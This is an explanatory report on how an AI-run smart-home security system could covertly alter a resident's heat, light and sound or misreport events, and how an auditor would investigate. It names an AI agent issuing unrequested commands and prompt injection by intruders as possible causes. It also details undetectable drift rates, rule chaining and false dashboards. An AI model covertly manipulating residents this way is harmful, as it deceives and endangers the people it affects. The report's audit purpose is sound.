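# Could an AI-run security system covertly manipulate a person's surroundings, and how would it be audited?

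## How an AI-run security system acts on a home, and what counts as covert manipulation

A connected security system is a group of household devices that share a network and take commands from a phone, a web service or a program. It includes cameras, door locks, motion detectors and alarms, and often heating, lamps and speakers. Older alarm systems monitored a building and rang a bell, but connected ones can also change conditions inside it by heating or cooling rooms, dimming lights, playing sound and locking doors. Some owners now let an AI agent choose the commands. An AI agent is a language-model system that operates devices through software tools its owner has connected to it. Li (2026) reported in *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude control your smart home* that Google opened its home platform to outside agents of this kind in September 2026.

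People who live with an AI-run security system may not control it. "Resident" here means anyone who lives in or regularly uses the space, whether or not they own any of the devices in it. The worry is that the system, or someone acting through it, could alter a resident's surroundings without the resident knowing.

### The parts, and the path of one command

A sensor measures something about the physical world, and an actuator changes something in it. NIST (2022), the US standards institute, gives thermometers and motion detectors as examples of sensors, and speakers and door locks as examples of actuators. Its newer guidelines, *Foundational Cybersecurity Activities for IoT Product Manufacturers* (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2026), count any local equipment with at least one sensor or actuator and at least one network connection as an Internet of Things (IoT) device.

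Few home devices work alone. Fagan and colleagues list three other components that commonly support them: a gateway in the home that translates and forwards data, an app on a phone or computer, and a "backend", meaning a remote service that stores or processes what the device sends. They count a component as part of the product if the product would stop working without it. By that test, if a thermostat needs the maker's server to run its schedule, that server is part of the product, even though it sits in a data centre the resident will never see. Here, "hub" means whichever local controller or cloud service passes commands to the devices and collects their reports.

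Two devices in the same room can connect in different ways. Fagan and colleagues draw an example home network in which a television connects directly to the home's ordinary network, while a light bulb needs a special gateway. An auditor who examined only the gateway would learn nothing about the television.

The AI agent controls these devices through sets of tools. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, a documentation page for a widely used home-automation program, describes how an app such as Claude or ChatGPT can do this. One set of tools covers the devices the owner has chosen to expose to voice assistants. A much wider set can read every device, log and history in the system and perform any action. This set is available only to administrators, who are account holders that can add devices and grant or remove other people's access. An agent's access to a home therefore depends on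 a choice that one account holder made during set-up.

Suppose a resident tells the agent at 10 p.m. to heat the bedroom to 20 °C. In a typical setup, the following happens.

1. The agent receives the request as text, along with whatever device readings its tools let it see.
2. It selects a tool and fills in the values: bedroom thermostat, target 20 °C.
3. The cloud service checks the account behind the agent. If that account may operate the thermostat, the command goes through. Nothing at this step establishes whether the person in the bedroom wants it.
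4. The hub passes the command to the thermostat, often by radio.
5. The thermostat stores the new target, compares it with its own temperature reading and calls for heat if the reading is lower. A valve opens, the radiator warms, and the air in the room slowly follows.
6. The thermostat sends its new state back up the chain, and the app shows a target of 20 °C.

This chain, from whoever or whatever starts a command to the actuator that carries it out, is the command path. A command does not have to start at the top of the chain. It can also come from a stored schedule, a rule that links a motion sensor to the heating, or a person turning the dial on the wall.

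On the return leg in step 6, the number shown on a phone may be a stored copy of the device's last report. Google, for example, keeps a cloud record of a household's devices called Home Graph, and its developer reference lists one function for reporting a device's state to that record and another for reading the stored states. Even when the copy is accurate, a target of 20 °C is only an instruction. The thermostat's own reading and the air temperature around the bed can each differ from it. The three roughly agree on most nights, so few people think about the difference.

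### Two conditions

An action by the system is covert manipulation of a resident if it meets two conditions. First, someone or something intends it to affect the resident's comfort, sleep, mood, beliefs or choices. Second, the resident does not notice the change, blames the wrong cause for it, or receives false information about it. An action that meets only the second condition is covert but not manipulation. Such actions are common in homes, such as when a thermostat lowers the temperature by half a degree at noon to save gas and the resident does not notice.

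The definition of covert manipulation borrows from a philosophical account by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), they define manipulation as hidden influence: someone affects another person's beliefs, desires, emotions, habits or behaviour without that person's awareness, or in a way that keeps them from becoming aware by undermining "usually reliable assumptions". Their main cases are targeted advertising, Uber's management of its drivers and political campaigning. In a companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they expect the same kind of manipulation in physical spaces that contain internet-connected sensors.

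On this account, manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion because it is hidden. Suppose a man wants his flatmate to move out. He could persuade her by offering money, or coerce her by threatening to cut off the heating. Either way, she knows that he wants her to leave, and she can weigh that, resent it or refuse. He could instead manipulate her by secretly cooling her room at night and letting her conclude that the flat is damp and unhealthy. She would then make her decision while mistaken about why the room is cold.

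The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that hiddenness is too vague to define manipulation. People never know everything that shapes their decisions, so it is unclear how much an influencer has to reveal. Susser and colleagues answer that people don't need a full explanation, because they can get by on reliable assumptions. A smoker who sees a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet roughly knows who put it there and why. But if alcohol companies had bribed officials to print the pictures so that smokers would turn to drink instead, the influence would be hidden even though the picture was in plain view.

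This answer applies well to a bedroom. A resident doesn't need to understand radiator valves to assume that a cold room at night means cold weather, an open window or a failing boiler, and that the heating is working towards the temperature shown on the thermostat. An action that exploits those assumptions is hidden in the relevant sense, even if she feels the cold. The definition of covert manipulation should therefore include false readings and changes that the resident blames on the wrong cause, as well as changes that nobody notices.

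Some philosophers think manipulation can be open. Anne Barnhill counts blatant guilt trips as manipulative, and Moti Gorin describes an employee who openly tempts a co-worker, a recovering alcoholic, to relapse so as to beat her to a promotion. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who knows about the pressure either cannot resist it, in which case it is coercion, or can resist and gives in for bad reasons. This reply seems a little hasty, since plenty of pressure falls between those two cases. But the dispute matters little to someone investigating a home, because open interference can be found without an audit. If a man sets off a siren every night and admits it, the people inside already know he is harassing them. Susser and colleagues also say that coercion is no less wrong than manipulation.

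An action can also count as manipulation when its motive is kind. In their example, a man's friends quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol, hoping he will see them and drink less, as he himself thinks he should. The friends have manipulated him, though manipulation can sometimes be justified. A domestic version would be secretly dimming the lamps at ten to get a flatmate to bed earlier.

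The two conditions are looser than the philosophers' account. Susser and colleagues are concerned with decisions, but the two conditions also cover effects that steer no decision, such as a cold room ruining someone's sleep. They also require that the manipulator intend to hide the influence. Here it is enough to intend the effect and leave the resident unaware, because an intention to conceal is harder to prove and the resident is no better off when there is none. The looser definition therefore includes some acts of kindness, such as a woman turning up the heating for a partner asleep under a thin blanket, which an auditor can note without taking further action.

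Intention is hard to judge when the AI agent itself chose the command, but an auditor doesn't need to settle whether a language model has intentions in the full human sense. The auditor can check what goal somebody gave the agent, what text it produced while selecting the command, and whether its behaviour changes with the resident's presence or state. If the cooling happens only when the bedroom is occupied, and saves no energy, an aim directed at the occupant becomes a more plausible explanation than an attempt to save energy.

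Manipulation is also hard to prove because it is what philosophers call a success concept, meaning that it has happened only if the influence worked. Susser and colleagues compare lying with deceiving. To show that someone lied, you need to examine only what they said and knew, but to show that they deceived another person, you must also find out what that person came to believe. Because such effects are so hard to establish, Susser and colleagues turn to "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. These practices are also a better target for an audit, since a system's commands can leave records and a person's beliefs at the time usually don't.

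*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues' companion article, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that anyone who claims a loss of autonomy must show it by empirical testing. If this is right, it is no harder to establish that a system manipulated a resident, but that finding does not show how much the manipulation harmed the resident's autonomy.

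### Surveillance, malfunction and forgotten automation

Using a camera to record a bedroom without changing anything in it is surveillance rather than manipulation, though it may be a more serious intrusion than turning off a radiator. Surveillance also makes manipulation easier. Susser and colleagues argue that constant data collection shows when and how a person is open to influence. For example, a motion sensor in a bedroom can show roughly when the sleeper last stirred, and so when a change is likely to go unnoticed.

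A malfunction fails the first condition because nobody intends its effect. A stuck valve, a flat battery or an agent that misreads a request can each make a room cold, and to the resident this feels the same as sabotage. A fault can later meet the condition if someone discovers it and leaves it alone because of what it does to the resident.

When a house seems to act by itself, the most ordinary explanation is probably automation that a resident agreed to and then forgot. For example, someone might accept an energy-saving schedule in September and wake up cold in November. The companion article defines a covert influence as one that the person is unaware of and could not easily become aware of if they tried. A schedule listed by name in the app, where the resident can open it, is not covert under that definition.

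Consent is weaker when one decision covers a great deal. According to Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features*, opting in to the company's AI features for the home applies to all eligible devices, including ones the household adds later. A person can therefore agree to AI features on a device they haven't bought yet. And if the account holder opted in before somebody else moved in, the newcomer never agreed at all.

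### Who could start a command

Many people and organisations have some way into a home's command path, and the resident may know of only a few of them.

- The administrator, through the main account.
- A co-resident, with their own login, their voice or a hand on the dial.
- A former partner who has moved out but whose phone still controls the house, a form of domestic abuse that Lachow (2019), in *Cyber Gaslighting*, described.
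- A landlord who installed the system and kept the main account.
- The vendor that makes the devices or runs the cloud service, along with its installers and maintainers. A software update can change how a device behaves without any command to that device in particular.
- An electricity or gas utility, where the household has joined a scheme that lets it adjust thermostats when demand is high.
- The police, most likely by way of the vendor or the account holder.
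- An intruder, with a stolen password or by prompt injection: instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, which the agent then follows as if its user had given them.
- The AI agent itself, if it issues a command that nobody asked for.

One person can appear on the list twice, such as a landlord who is also the administrator. The agent can carry out commands for almost everyone else on the list, so a record that names the agent as the sender of a command does not show who initiated it.

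Residents who are not customers are in the weakest position. Fagan and colleagues note that people can come into contact with a product without choosing to, merely by being the subject of a sensor or being "involved in an actuation". They add that people further removed from the relationship between customer and manufacturer generally have less influence over the product's security.

### The cold bedroom

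In an invented example, a tenant rents a flat with twelve connected devices, including a thermostat that controls the bedroom heating. The landlord holds the administrator account and has connected an AI agent to the system. The thermostat's target normally stays at 20 °C all night, but on five nights out of fourteen, the bedroom turns cold after 03:12.

If the flat ran on Google's platform, the tenant would probably be a "Member" rather than an administrator. Google recommends administrator access for trusted partners and people who co-manage the home, and the Member role for people who should have limited control. 9to5Google explained when the role appeared that members can use devices by default but cannot add or edit them. Members also need an extra permission to see the activity history, so a tenant without it could adjust the heating but could not look up what had turned it down.

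The recurring time suggests that something with a clock caused the change, but that could be the boiler, a forgotten schedule, a utility's server, the landlord's phone or the agent. Nine nights without trouble count against a simple nightly timer, but the cause could still be a timer that runs only on certain days of the week or a fault that occurs only in cold weather. The auditor has to establish whether anyone or anything commanded the change, whether they did it for its effect on the tenant, and whether the tenant had a fair chance of finding out.

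## What the system could change without the resident noticing

The audit starts with an inventory of the actuators, because an auditor can't work out who or what turned the bedroom cold without knowing which devices in the flat could have done it. The inventory takes an afternoon and doesn't require access to anyone's records.

### The inventory

The auditor can begin with the device list in the app, but should then walk through every room, because the app lists only devices that somebody has connected to it. For each actuator, the auditor records its range of settings, the smallest step between two settings, how quickly it acts, what physically limits it, and how a person standing next to it can override it. Some of this is in the manual, and the auditor can find the rest by sending each device its lowest and highest settings and timing what happens. A smart plug's range depends on the appliance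 plugged into it, which could be a lamp that changes the lighting or a fan heater that changes the temperature.

In the invented flat, ten of the twelve devices can change something. The figures are invented too.

| Actuator | Range | Smallest step | Speed | Physical limit | Manual override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom thermostat | Target of 5–30 °C, energy-saving mode, off | 0.5 °C | Target changes in seconds, air over hours | Radiator can heat but not cool | Dial on the wall |
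| Bedroom lamp | 0–100% | 1% | Instant, or a slow fade | 800 lumens | Wall switch |
| Hall lamp | 0–100% | 1% | Instant, or a slow fade | 800 lumens | Wall switch |
| Bedroom blind | Open to closed | 1% | 30 seconds | Audible motor | Pull cord |
| Bedroom speaker | Volume 0–100 | 1 | Instant | 85 decibels at one metre | Buttons, plug |
| Humidifier | On or off | None | Humidity rises over an hour or so | 300 ml of water an hour | Switch, plug |
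| Bedroom extractor fan | On or off | None | Starts at once, air changes over an hour | 60 m³ of air an hour | Pull switch |
| Front-door lock | Locked or unlocked | None | Two seconds | Moves one bolt | Key outside, thumb-turn inside |
| Siren | On or off | None | Instant | 105 decibels at one metre | Keypad code |
| Doorbell camera's speaker | Speech, volume 0–100 | 1 | About a second | Audible only near the door | None |

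The other two devices are a motion sensor in the bedroom and a contact sensor on the bedroom window. They don't move anything themselves, but either one can trigger a rule that does.

The range column needs care because one device may accept several kinds of command with the same effect. *go-google-home-mcp*, a third-party program that connects AI agents to Nest thermostats, can change a thermostat's mode, target temperatures, energy-saving setting and fan timer. An agent using it could let a bedroom go cold by lowering the target temperature, switching on the energy-saving setting or turning the heating off. An auditor who searched only for a lowered target would miss the other two methods.

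The override column shows what the tenant could do about a change once she noticed it. She can turn the dial back up, but only if she is awake and has worked out that the thermostat is the cause.

### What Google lets an outside agent do

On Google's platform, the landlord's agent can reach these devices through Home MCP, which Google opened to early users on 16 September 2026. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard that Anthropic created for connecting AI models to outside data and tools (Tom's Guide, *Google just made a huge smart home move*). Any agent that supports the standard can connect. Google names Claude, Hermes, OpenClaw and its own Antigravity as examples (Constantin, 2026, *Google Home opens up to Claude, OpenClaw and any other MCP agent*).

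According to *Agents At The Door*, a newsletter article, a connected agent can list every room and device in the home, monitor their current state, operate them with chosen values, and analyse the history of events. Engadget's *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard* quotes Google as saying that agents can work with "all of the devices and event history". The agent can therefore check whether a command worked, and can use the events of past weeks to learn when the household usually goes to bed.

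Google blocks agents from unlocking doors, whatever other permissions they hold. Tom's Guide adds that they cannot open garage doors or disarm alarms, though the other reports of the launch mention only doors. It is unclear whether an agent may lock a door, because Constantin writes in one place that Google blocks unlocking and in another that door locks "stay off limits". The difference matters because an agent that can lock doors could lock a resident out. An auditor should test the lock command rather than rely on either description.

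When Google first let its Gemini chatbot control home devices, it published a notice of the limits, which Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, copied out. Gemini could not perform some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors, but it could operate lights, heating and cooling, window coverings and televisions. The restrictions make sense as protection against burglars, who need doors opened but have no use for the thermostat. Someone who wanted to disrupt a tenant's sleep, or make her think the flat was damp, would use heat, light and sound, which Google let Gemini control.

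*Agents At The Door* describes two further restrictions on what an agent can do to a particular person. A household manager must separately authorise access to data about familiar faces, and the agent cannot yet create automations, which are stored rules that run by themselves. If the landlord's agent cooled the bedroom through Home MCP, it would therefore have had to send a new command on each of the five nights. A stored rule that runs at 03:12 must have come from somewhere else. Google reportedly plans to let agents create automations, so the auditor needs to know whether the service allowed this on the nights in question.

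Few households can turn on Home MCP at present. It requires the Premium Advanced subscription, which costs $20 a month, and works only in the United States and in English. The subscriber also has to create a project on Google's cloud platform, set up a consent screen, obtain a client ID and secret, and enter the address where Google should return the agent after login. Google suggests asking the agent to do this configuration. The person connecting the agent can complete every step on Constantin's list without involving anyone else who lives in the home, so a landlord with the main account could do it without the tenant's help.

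Google warns in its developer documentation, which Constantin quotes, that connecting an agent "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour", depending on the agent. Google controls which commands its service accepts, but not how Claude or OpenClaw decides which ones to send. Two homes with identical devices and permissions could therefore behave differently because their owners chose different agents, or because one agent received an update. An auditor's inventory should record the agent and its version along with the hardware.

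On other platforms, the limits depend on the owner's settings. In Home Assistant, the main connection gives an agent every set of tools by default, including the administrators' set and any that come with later additions. The read-only option is off by default and applies only to that connection. Each set of tools also has its own web address, which is never read-only, so an auditor who checked only that the read-only option was on could miss an agent with full control through another address. According to Home Assistant's instructions, Claude asks permission before it uses a tool, but the request goes to the person at the keyboard, who is the landlord in the invented flat.

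### Changes that escape notice

People notice sudden changes far better than slow ones. Lynette Jones's review *Thermal touch* (2009) reports that a person can miss a change of 4 or 5 °C in skin temperature if it is slower than half a degree a minute and the skin stays within a neutral range of about 30 to 36 °C. These figures are for skin, which cools much more slowly than the air in the room when someone is under a duvet.

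ASHRAE Standard 55, an American standard for thermal comfort, allows a room's temperature to drift by up to 2.2 °C in one hour and 3.3 °C in four. These limits are for people who are awake. A person might notice a smaller drift and not mind it, so the limits are not detection thresholds, but they give the auditor a rough idea of how much the temperature can change before people tend to object.

A room without heating cools on roughly this curve:

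T(t) = T_out + (T_start − T_out) × e^(−t/τ)

Here T_out is the temperature outside, t is the time since the heating stopped, and τ, in hours, describes how well the room holds its heat. Suppose the tenant's bedroom starts at 20 °C, it is 4 °C outside, and τ is 20 hours. If the heating stops at 03:12, the room is at 19.2 °C an hour later and 17.8 °C by 06:12. The drop stays within the standard's limits throughout. The tenant might sleep badly and wake up in a chilly room without having felt the temperature fall.

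How far the system could dim the lights without the resident noticing depends on what else is lighting the room. In laboratory tests at Canada's National Research Council, Guy Newsham and colleagues (2008) found that they could dim office lights by about a fifth before many people noticed if there was no daylight, and by considerably more if there was. The resident is even less likely to notice a lamp that fades over half an hour at dusk, because they expect the room to get darker.

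A common rule in acoustics is that listeners can just tell apart two sound levels that differ by about one decibel in a quiet laboratory, or about three in ordinary conditions. The numbers on a speaker's volume scale aren't decibels, so the auditor has to measure how much one step changes the sound. The auditor also has to measure the effect of vague commands. Google lets people ask for a room to be "a little warmer" or for the volume to go down "a tad", and the software sets the size of the change (Google, 2026).

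These thresholds are of little use if nobody was in the room when the change was made. A resident who comes home to a bedroom two degrees cooler can compare it only with her memory, and having just been outdoors may affect how warm the room feels. A system with a motion sensor can wait until the room is empty before changing the temperature. The auditor should therefore use published thresholds as a guide to which changes are worth testing, and should not tell a resident that she could not have felt a change because it fell below one of them.

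### Small actions that combine through the room

Devices that never exchange a message can still affect each other through the air they share. *From Ideal to Real* (Li, Ban and colleagues, 2026) simulates a home with seven devices, including a heater, an air conditioner, a window, a vent and a humidifier. An open window can lower the temperature and may raise the humidity, depending on the weather. The air conditioner cools the room and tends to dry it. Each of these changes can trigger another device's rule.

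Researchers simulated a home, using six years of data, to find combinations of sensible-looking choices that break a rule. Language models played the people in the house and decided which devices to switch on or off, while a checker looked for violations of ten rules the researchers had written. One rule forbids running the heater and the air conditioner together. Others require the heater to be on when an occupied room falls below a minimum temperature, and the vent to be on when the humidity goes above a maximum.

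The set-up shows how such conflicts arise, but it is weak evidence of how often they happen in real homes, because the models, Vicuna and Llama 2, are several generations old and most of the devices could only be on or off. The underlying problem doesn't depend on the models, though. Li and colleagues describe earlier work on 267 apps for Samsung's SmartThings platform, which grouped conflicts by whether the apps interacted through the same device, a shared software variable, or the same physical medium, such as the air. An auditor who reads the rules one at a time is likely to miss the last kind, because neither rule refers to the other.

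In the invented flat, suppose the landlord once set up a rule that starts the bedroom's extractor fan when the humidity is high. The fan draws in cold air from outside and doubles the rate at which the room loses heat, so τ falls from 20 hours to 10. Normally this has little effect on the temperature, because the thermostat detects the drop and the radiator makes up for it. But if the agent turns the heating off to save energy and runs the humidifier because the air is dry, the humidifier will trigger the fan. By 06:12 the bedroom would be at 15.9 °C, compared with 17.8 °C without the fan.

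Each command in that sequence has an ordinary reason, and nobody ordered the fan to run. The result could be an accident, or someone who knew about the rule could have used it to keep their own commands looking harmless. An auditor can't tell which without knowing about the combination, so the inventory should list the rooms each actuator affects, the measurements it can alter, and the rules that depend on those measurements.

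### Misinforming without moving anything

A system can also mislead a resident by misreporting what happened, without operating any actuator. Google's cameras now provide written descriptions of what they record, and its assistant can read aloud a summary of the day called a "Home Brief". People can ask whether the dog got on the couch or when the nanny came home, and many will accept the answer without watching the video.

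These summaries contain mistakes. One of them, a report that a deer had briefly entered the family room, gave Ars Technica the headline for its 2025 review of living with Gemini in the home. Google's 2026 release notes describe fixes for several kinds of error. In April Google said it had made its camera descriptions more accurate. In May it reduced how often Gemini wrongly claimed that it couldn't do something, such as control the lights. In June it let owners tell the system about their pets to reduce misidentifications. Google says that Gemini helped write the release notes and that they may need corrections. An auditor can't tell from Google's assurances that errors are rarer how many remain.

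In May, Google said it had fixed a problem with Gemini mixing up a.m. and p.m. when setting alarms. This is directly relevant to the cold bedroom. Although the notes mention only alarms, an auditor investigating an event at 03:12 should at least check whether someone meant it to happen at 15:12.

Some of the information in these summaries is entered by people instead of being drawn from the video. Owners can save facts such as "our nanny's name is Alice", and Gemini then searches for a face labelled Alice when someone asks about the nanny. Anyone who can edit the saved facts or face labels can therefore influence the answers. If a landlord labelled his own face as the boiler engineer's, a tenant who asked who had been at the door might be told it was the boiler engineer. The video would still be accurate, so the auditor should compare a sample of summaries with the footage and read the saved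 facts and face labels.

Home MCP gives an outside agent more ways to inform or misinform a household. Constantin reports that an agent can send a spoken message through a Google speaker and build a dashboard to replace the normal screen of the Google Home app. A tenant who relied on such a dashboard would see whatever number the agent put there. It could show 20 °C all night while the bedroom cooled, perhaps because a programming error made it display the target temperature instead of the measured one. The tenant could detect the error with a cheap thermometer on the bedside table.

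The reasons an agent gives for its commands need the same check, because they can sound reasonable and still be wrong about the conditions the agent was responding to. Li and colleagues chose two example answers for their language models to imitate. One of them turns on the heater because the room is at 0 °C, and a few lines later leaves the air conditioner off because the room is at 16 °C. Each decision is sensible on its own, but the same room cannot be at both temperatures.

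### Machines that speak and sound alarms

When a camera's description of a scene can trigger other devices, a wrong description can have physical effects. Google added this ability in May 2026. An owner types in an event, such as a person taking out the rubbish, and the system runs the chosen actions when the camera appears to show it. If face recognition is on, the event can involve a named person, as in Google's example, "Luke gets out of car". The feature could turn on the porch light when Luke arrives, but it could also turn off the heating, and it would do the same for a visitor the camera mistook for Luke.

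Stored rules can also perform security functions. Droid Life reported early in 2026 that Google Home automations could now arm a security system. Google also announced that it was offering app developers live video, event history and two-way talk through its cameras, so an outside company's app can also speak to people at the door.

Alarm companies use these abilities to drive off strangers. SimpliSafe, an American alarm company, has sold a service in which software picks out a person near the house and alerts a human guard, who can speak through the camera, turn on its light and sound its siren. Ring, Amazon's doorbell brand, has introduced an assistant that talks with visitors by itself. SimpliSafe's guard decides whether to confront someone. If an AI agent made that decision instead, the person in front of the camera would be the first human able to catch a mistake.

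A resident will notice a siren but may not know what set it off. If it sounds at three in the morning and the app shows an alert that someone was at the door, she may spend weeks afraid of a prowler when the camera actually saw a fox, or when the landlord tested the siren and didn't correct the alert. For each loud or speaking device, the auditor should record the explanation the system gives the resident when it goes off.

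### What the system cannot do

An inventory also shows what the system could not have done. No software can turn a purely mechanical lock, close a window that has no motor or dim a lamp that is unplugged at the wall. If the tenant finds her window open, its contact sensor might have recorded the change, but only a person or the wind could have opened it. A person who blames the system for everything odd at home will often be wrong, and an auditor can use the table to explain this kindly.

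Limits in hardware are firmer than limits in software. The thermostat's lowest target of 5 °C is a number in its program, and the manufacturer could change it with an update. Google's refusal to let agents unlock doors is a rule on Google's servers and covers only commands that come through Google, so a lock that also connects to its manufacturer's app may still open from there. The radiator cannot cool the room whatever command it receives, and the speaker cannot play louder than its amplifier allows. The auditor should mark each limit in the table as hardware or software.

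Physical limits can narrow down why the bedroom got cold before the auditor reads any logs. Suppose a thermometer by the tenant's bed showed 20 °C at 03:12 and 14 °C an hour later, with 4 °C outside. With the heating off and everything else shut, the room would take more than nine hours to cool that much. Even with the extractor fan running, it would take nearly five. The thermostat may have contributed, but a lot of cold air must have come in some other way, so the auditor should check the window.

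## Cases in which people and companies acted on residents through their devices

Past cases show who has acted on residents through their devices and how the residents found out. Most documented cases involve partners and former partners, but an electricity company, an online retailer, an alarm technician and strangers have also done this.

### Partners and former partners

Lachow's article on cyber gaslighting followed a 2018 New York Times report by Bowles, *Thermostats, Locks and Lights*. The report drew on more than 30 interviews with domestic abuse victims, their lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders. One woman said she had turned on her air conditioner and it switched off without her touching it. Another said the code for her front-door lock changed every day and she could not work out why. A third kept hearing the doorbell when nobody was there. People who called helplines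 said they felt as if they were going crazy.

Bowles doesn't say whether or how any of these three women found the cause. A faulty button can make a doorbell ring, and an air conditioner can switch itself off. A fault is a much less likely explanation for a lock code that changes daily, since somebody normally has to enter a new one. The accounts from women who spoke to the newspaper directly are stronger evidence, because domestic violence workers and lawyers who had handled their cases corroborated them.

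In the report, Graciela Rodriguez, who ran a 30-bed emergency shelter in California, described people arriving with stories of thermostats that suddenly jumped to 100 °F (38 °C) and speakers that started blasting music. She said they realised they were being abused after a few days at the shelter. By then they had left the house and were among people who had heard similar stories.

Other women knew all along who was responsible. A doctor in Silicon Valley told Bowles that her husband, an engineer, controlled the thermostat, the lights and the music. She didn't know how to remove him from the accounts, and planned to pull the thermostat out of the wall. His behaviour was abusive but not covert in the sense used here, because she knew what he was doing. Accounts of device-enabled abuse often mix open and hidden interference, so the total number of cases is a poor measure of how often residents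 are deceived.

Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*, interviewed 20 people in the United States between June 2022 and April 2023. Three were survivors of abuse, and 17 were advocates, who help survivors plan for their safety, attend court and find other services. The interviewees described 39 instances of abuse through devices, each defined as one survivor, one device and one type of abuse. A survivor whose partner misused both the lights and a camera would therefore count at least twice.

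Most of what the participants described was surveillance. Fourteen mentioned hidden location trackers and 13 mentioned hidden cameras. Stephenson and colleagues count seven participants who described a partner disturbing the home environment, but their list includes one advocate twice, so the number is probably six. Two described abusers restricting access, for instance by changing the code on a shared smart lock to lock the survivor out of her own home.

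The disturbances included flickering lights, changes in temperature, unwanted television programmes and voices through a speaker. In one case, flickering lights kept the survivor awake and temperature swings raised her energy bill. Some abusers replaced the background picture on a television or smart display with nude photographs of the survivor. The photographs were clearly deliberate, but a survivor could easily mistake the flickering lights or temperature changes for a malfunction.

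Survivors usually identified the cause by elimination. An advocate described a woman whose partner was harassing her through a smart thermostat. The woman couldn't prove it was him, but the advocate asked, "who else has that control?" This reasoning works well when only two people have the password and one has left the house, but it would work badly in the invented flat, where several people and companies could have changed the temperature.

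Another survivor checked the settings of a Ring doorbell and found her partner's smartphone listed as an authorised device. He had told her he didn't have access on his phone, so she hadn't thought he was watching. She also saw his contacts displayed on her smart speaker, which showed that his account was connected to it. Neither discovery required technical skill, but she had to know which screen to check or happen to see the contacts on the speaker.

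Other discoveries also depended largely on chance. One survivor noticed a hidden camera because its low-battery light was on. In another home, a Wi-Fi technician examining the router saw that hidden cameras were connected to it. About half of the interviews included an accidental discovery like these. The study might therefore have missed partners who were more careful or luckier.

Advocates said that clients often still felt watched after a mechanic or technician had looked for a device and found none. Stephenson and colleagues point out that there may have been no device in some of these cases. Without a rigorous way to rule out abuse, even people who wrongly suspect it can't be reassured.

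The study shows how abuse can happen and how people discover it, but not how often either occurs. Its participants were mostly white women in the Midwest, and most described events in other people's lives. Advocates often met a client only once and never learned how the case ended.

In *Smart Homes, Smart Harms*, Knittel (2023) interviewed survivors living in Michigan and analysed a Reddit community where people sought relationship advice, as part of her doctoral research at Michigan State University. She found that survivors began to suspect a partner of using technology to violate their privacy, then weighed the evidence and possible explanations themselves before taking action. Most avoided the police and turned to friends or relatives who knew about computers.

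One of her interviewees, whom she calls Maggie, had separated from her child's father. During a visit to his son, he installed wireless cameras in her home that he could view and control from his phone. He often phoned when Maggie left the house and seemed to know where she was going. If she took the baby to a clinic, he would ask whether the baby was ill. She wondered whether he was following her or had asked someone to watch the house. She learned about the cameras when her new boyfriend asked why she kept one behind the television. Her ex claimed they were there to keep her and the baby safe.

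Maggie's case involved surveillance rather than a change to her surroundings, but it shows why an auditor shouldn't check only the devices a resident knows about. The cameras belonged to her ex, so changing her passwords would not have removed his access. A visitor found one of them because he had no reason to assume it belonged there.

### How much skill it takes

These abusers rarely need to break into anything. Lachow observed that they use the devices as the makers intended, without installing malware, so an antivirus program has nothing to detect.

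Brown, Harkin and Tanczer (2024), in *Safeguarding the “Internet of Things” for Victim-Survivors of Domestic and Family Violence*, tested 13 popular products for ways one user could harm another. The products included cameras, doorbells, smart speakers with screens, a light bulb and an air-conditioner controller. Between January and April 2020, they set up each one according to its instructions and created several accounts, without trying to hack anything.

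They identified seven design features that could make abuse easier. Several products, including popular smart-home hubs, often made it unclear which users had access to the device or its data. They also found that people with an administrator's account could configure devices in ways that gave them power over the other users. Manufacturers may have changed these products since 2020, so an auditor should check whether the findings apply to a current device.

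In *Spy-oT* (2025), Turk and Hutchings asked people to explore household devices and find ways to misuse them. Participants with very different levels of technical expertise all concentrated on non-technical methods. The study shows what people can find when asked to look, not what abusers do at home. Still, it suggests that an auditor shouldn't rule out a suspect for being bad with computers.

### How common it is

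Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many residents experience this. Bowles found no organisation counting cases in 2018, and Knittel wrote five years later that researchers had still not documented how common it was. Stephenson and colleagues thought that abuse through home devices was less common than other abuse through technology, and they struggled to find people to interview. They added that survivors often can't find proof, which would keep some cases out of any count.

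The larger surveys cover more than abuse through home devices. *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* (2026), a briefing from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, cites a representative survey of more than 4,500 Australian adults. In it, 51% said they had experienced some form of abuse through technology, and 37% of those said it had happened in a current or former intimate relationship, which works out to about 19% of all adults. These figures include abuse by phone and on social media, and eSafety gives no separate figure for home devices.

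eSafety also explains why existing surveys miss part of the problem. They tend to ask about single incidents, whereas coercive control is a pattern of behaviour that builds up over time. A cold bedroom on one night would hardly seem worth reporting to a survey, and even the fifth cold night might seem to be a matter for a heating engineer.

Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, has a team that deals with abuse through technology and money. Brodie reports in *Lessons from the Frontline* that referrals to the team rose by 78% between the financial years 2024/25 and 2025/26. Greater awareness among police and social workers could account for some of the rise. Brodie says reports of hidden surveillance and misused home devices continue to grow, but doesn't give their share of referrals. She also says survivors frequently describe feeling "paranoid" or "uneasy" at home without being able to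 identify how a partner is using the devices.

A general household survey could in principle provide a better figure. For *Can Prosuming Become Perilous?*, Sovacool, Furszyfer-Del Rio and Martiskainen (2021) surveyed a representative sample of 1,032 British householders. They were interested in domestic abuse but did not ask about it directly, because they thought the subject too sensitive for a general survey about smart homes. This was reasonable, but it meant they had to infer a risk from answers about knowledge and trust.

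Experts don't yet share a standard way to measure tech abuse. *Defining and Conceptualizing Technology-Facilitated Abuse (“Tech Abuse”)* (Koukopoulos, Janickyj and Tanczer, 2025) surveyed 316 academics, practitioners and policymakers over three rounds and found that they had little familiarity with existing measurement tools.

Any future count of such cases will miss people who never noticed the interference or mistook it for a boiler fault, and it may include people who wrongly blamed a former partner for an ordinary fault. The evidence is enough to show that auditors should take complaints seriously, but it provides no base rate for judging how likely a particular complaint is to be correct.

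### Companies that acted on their customers

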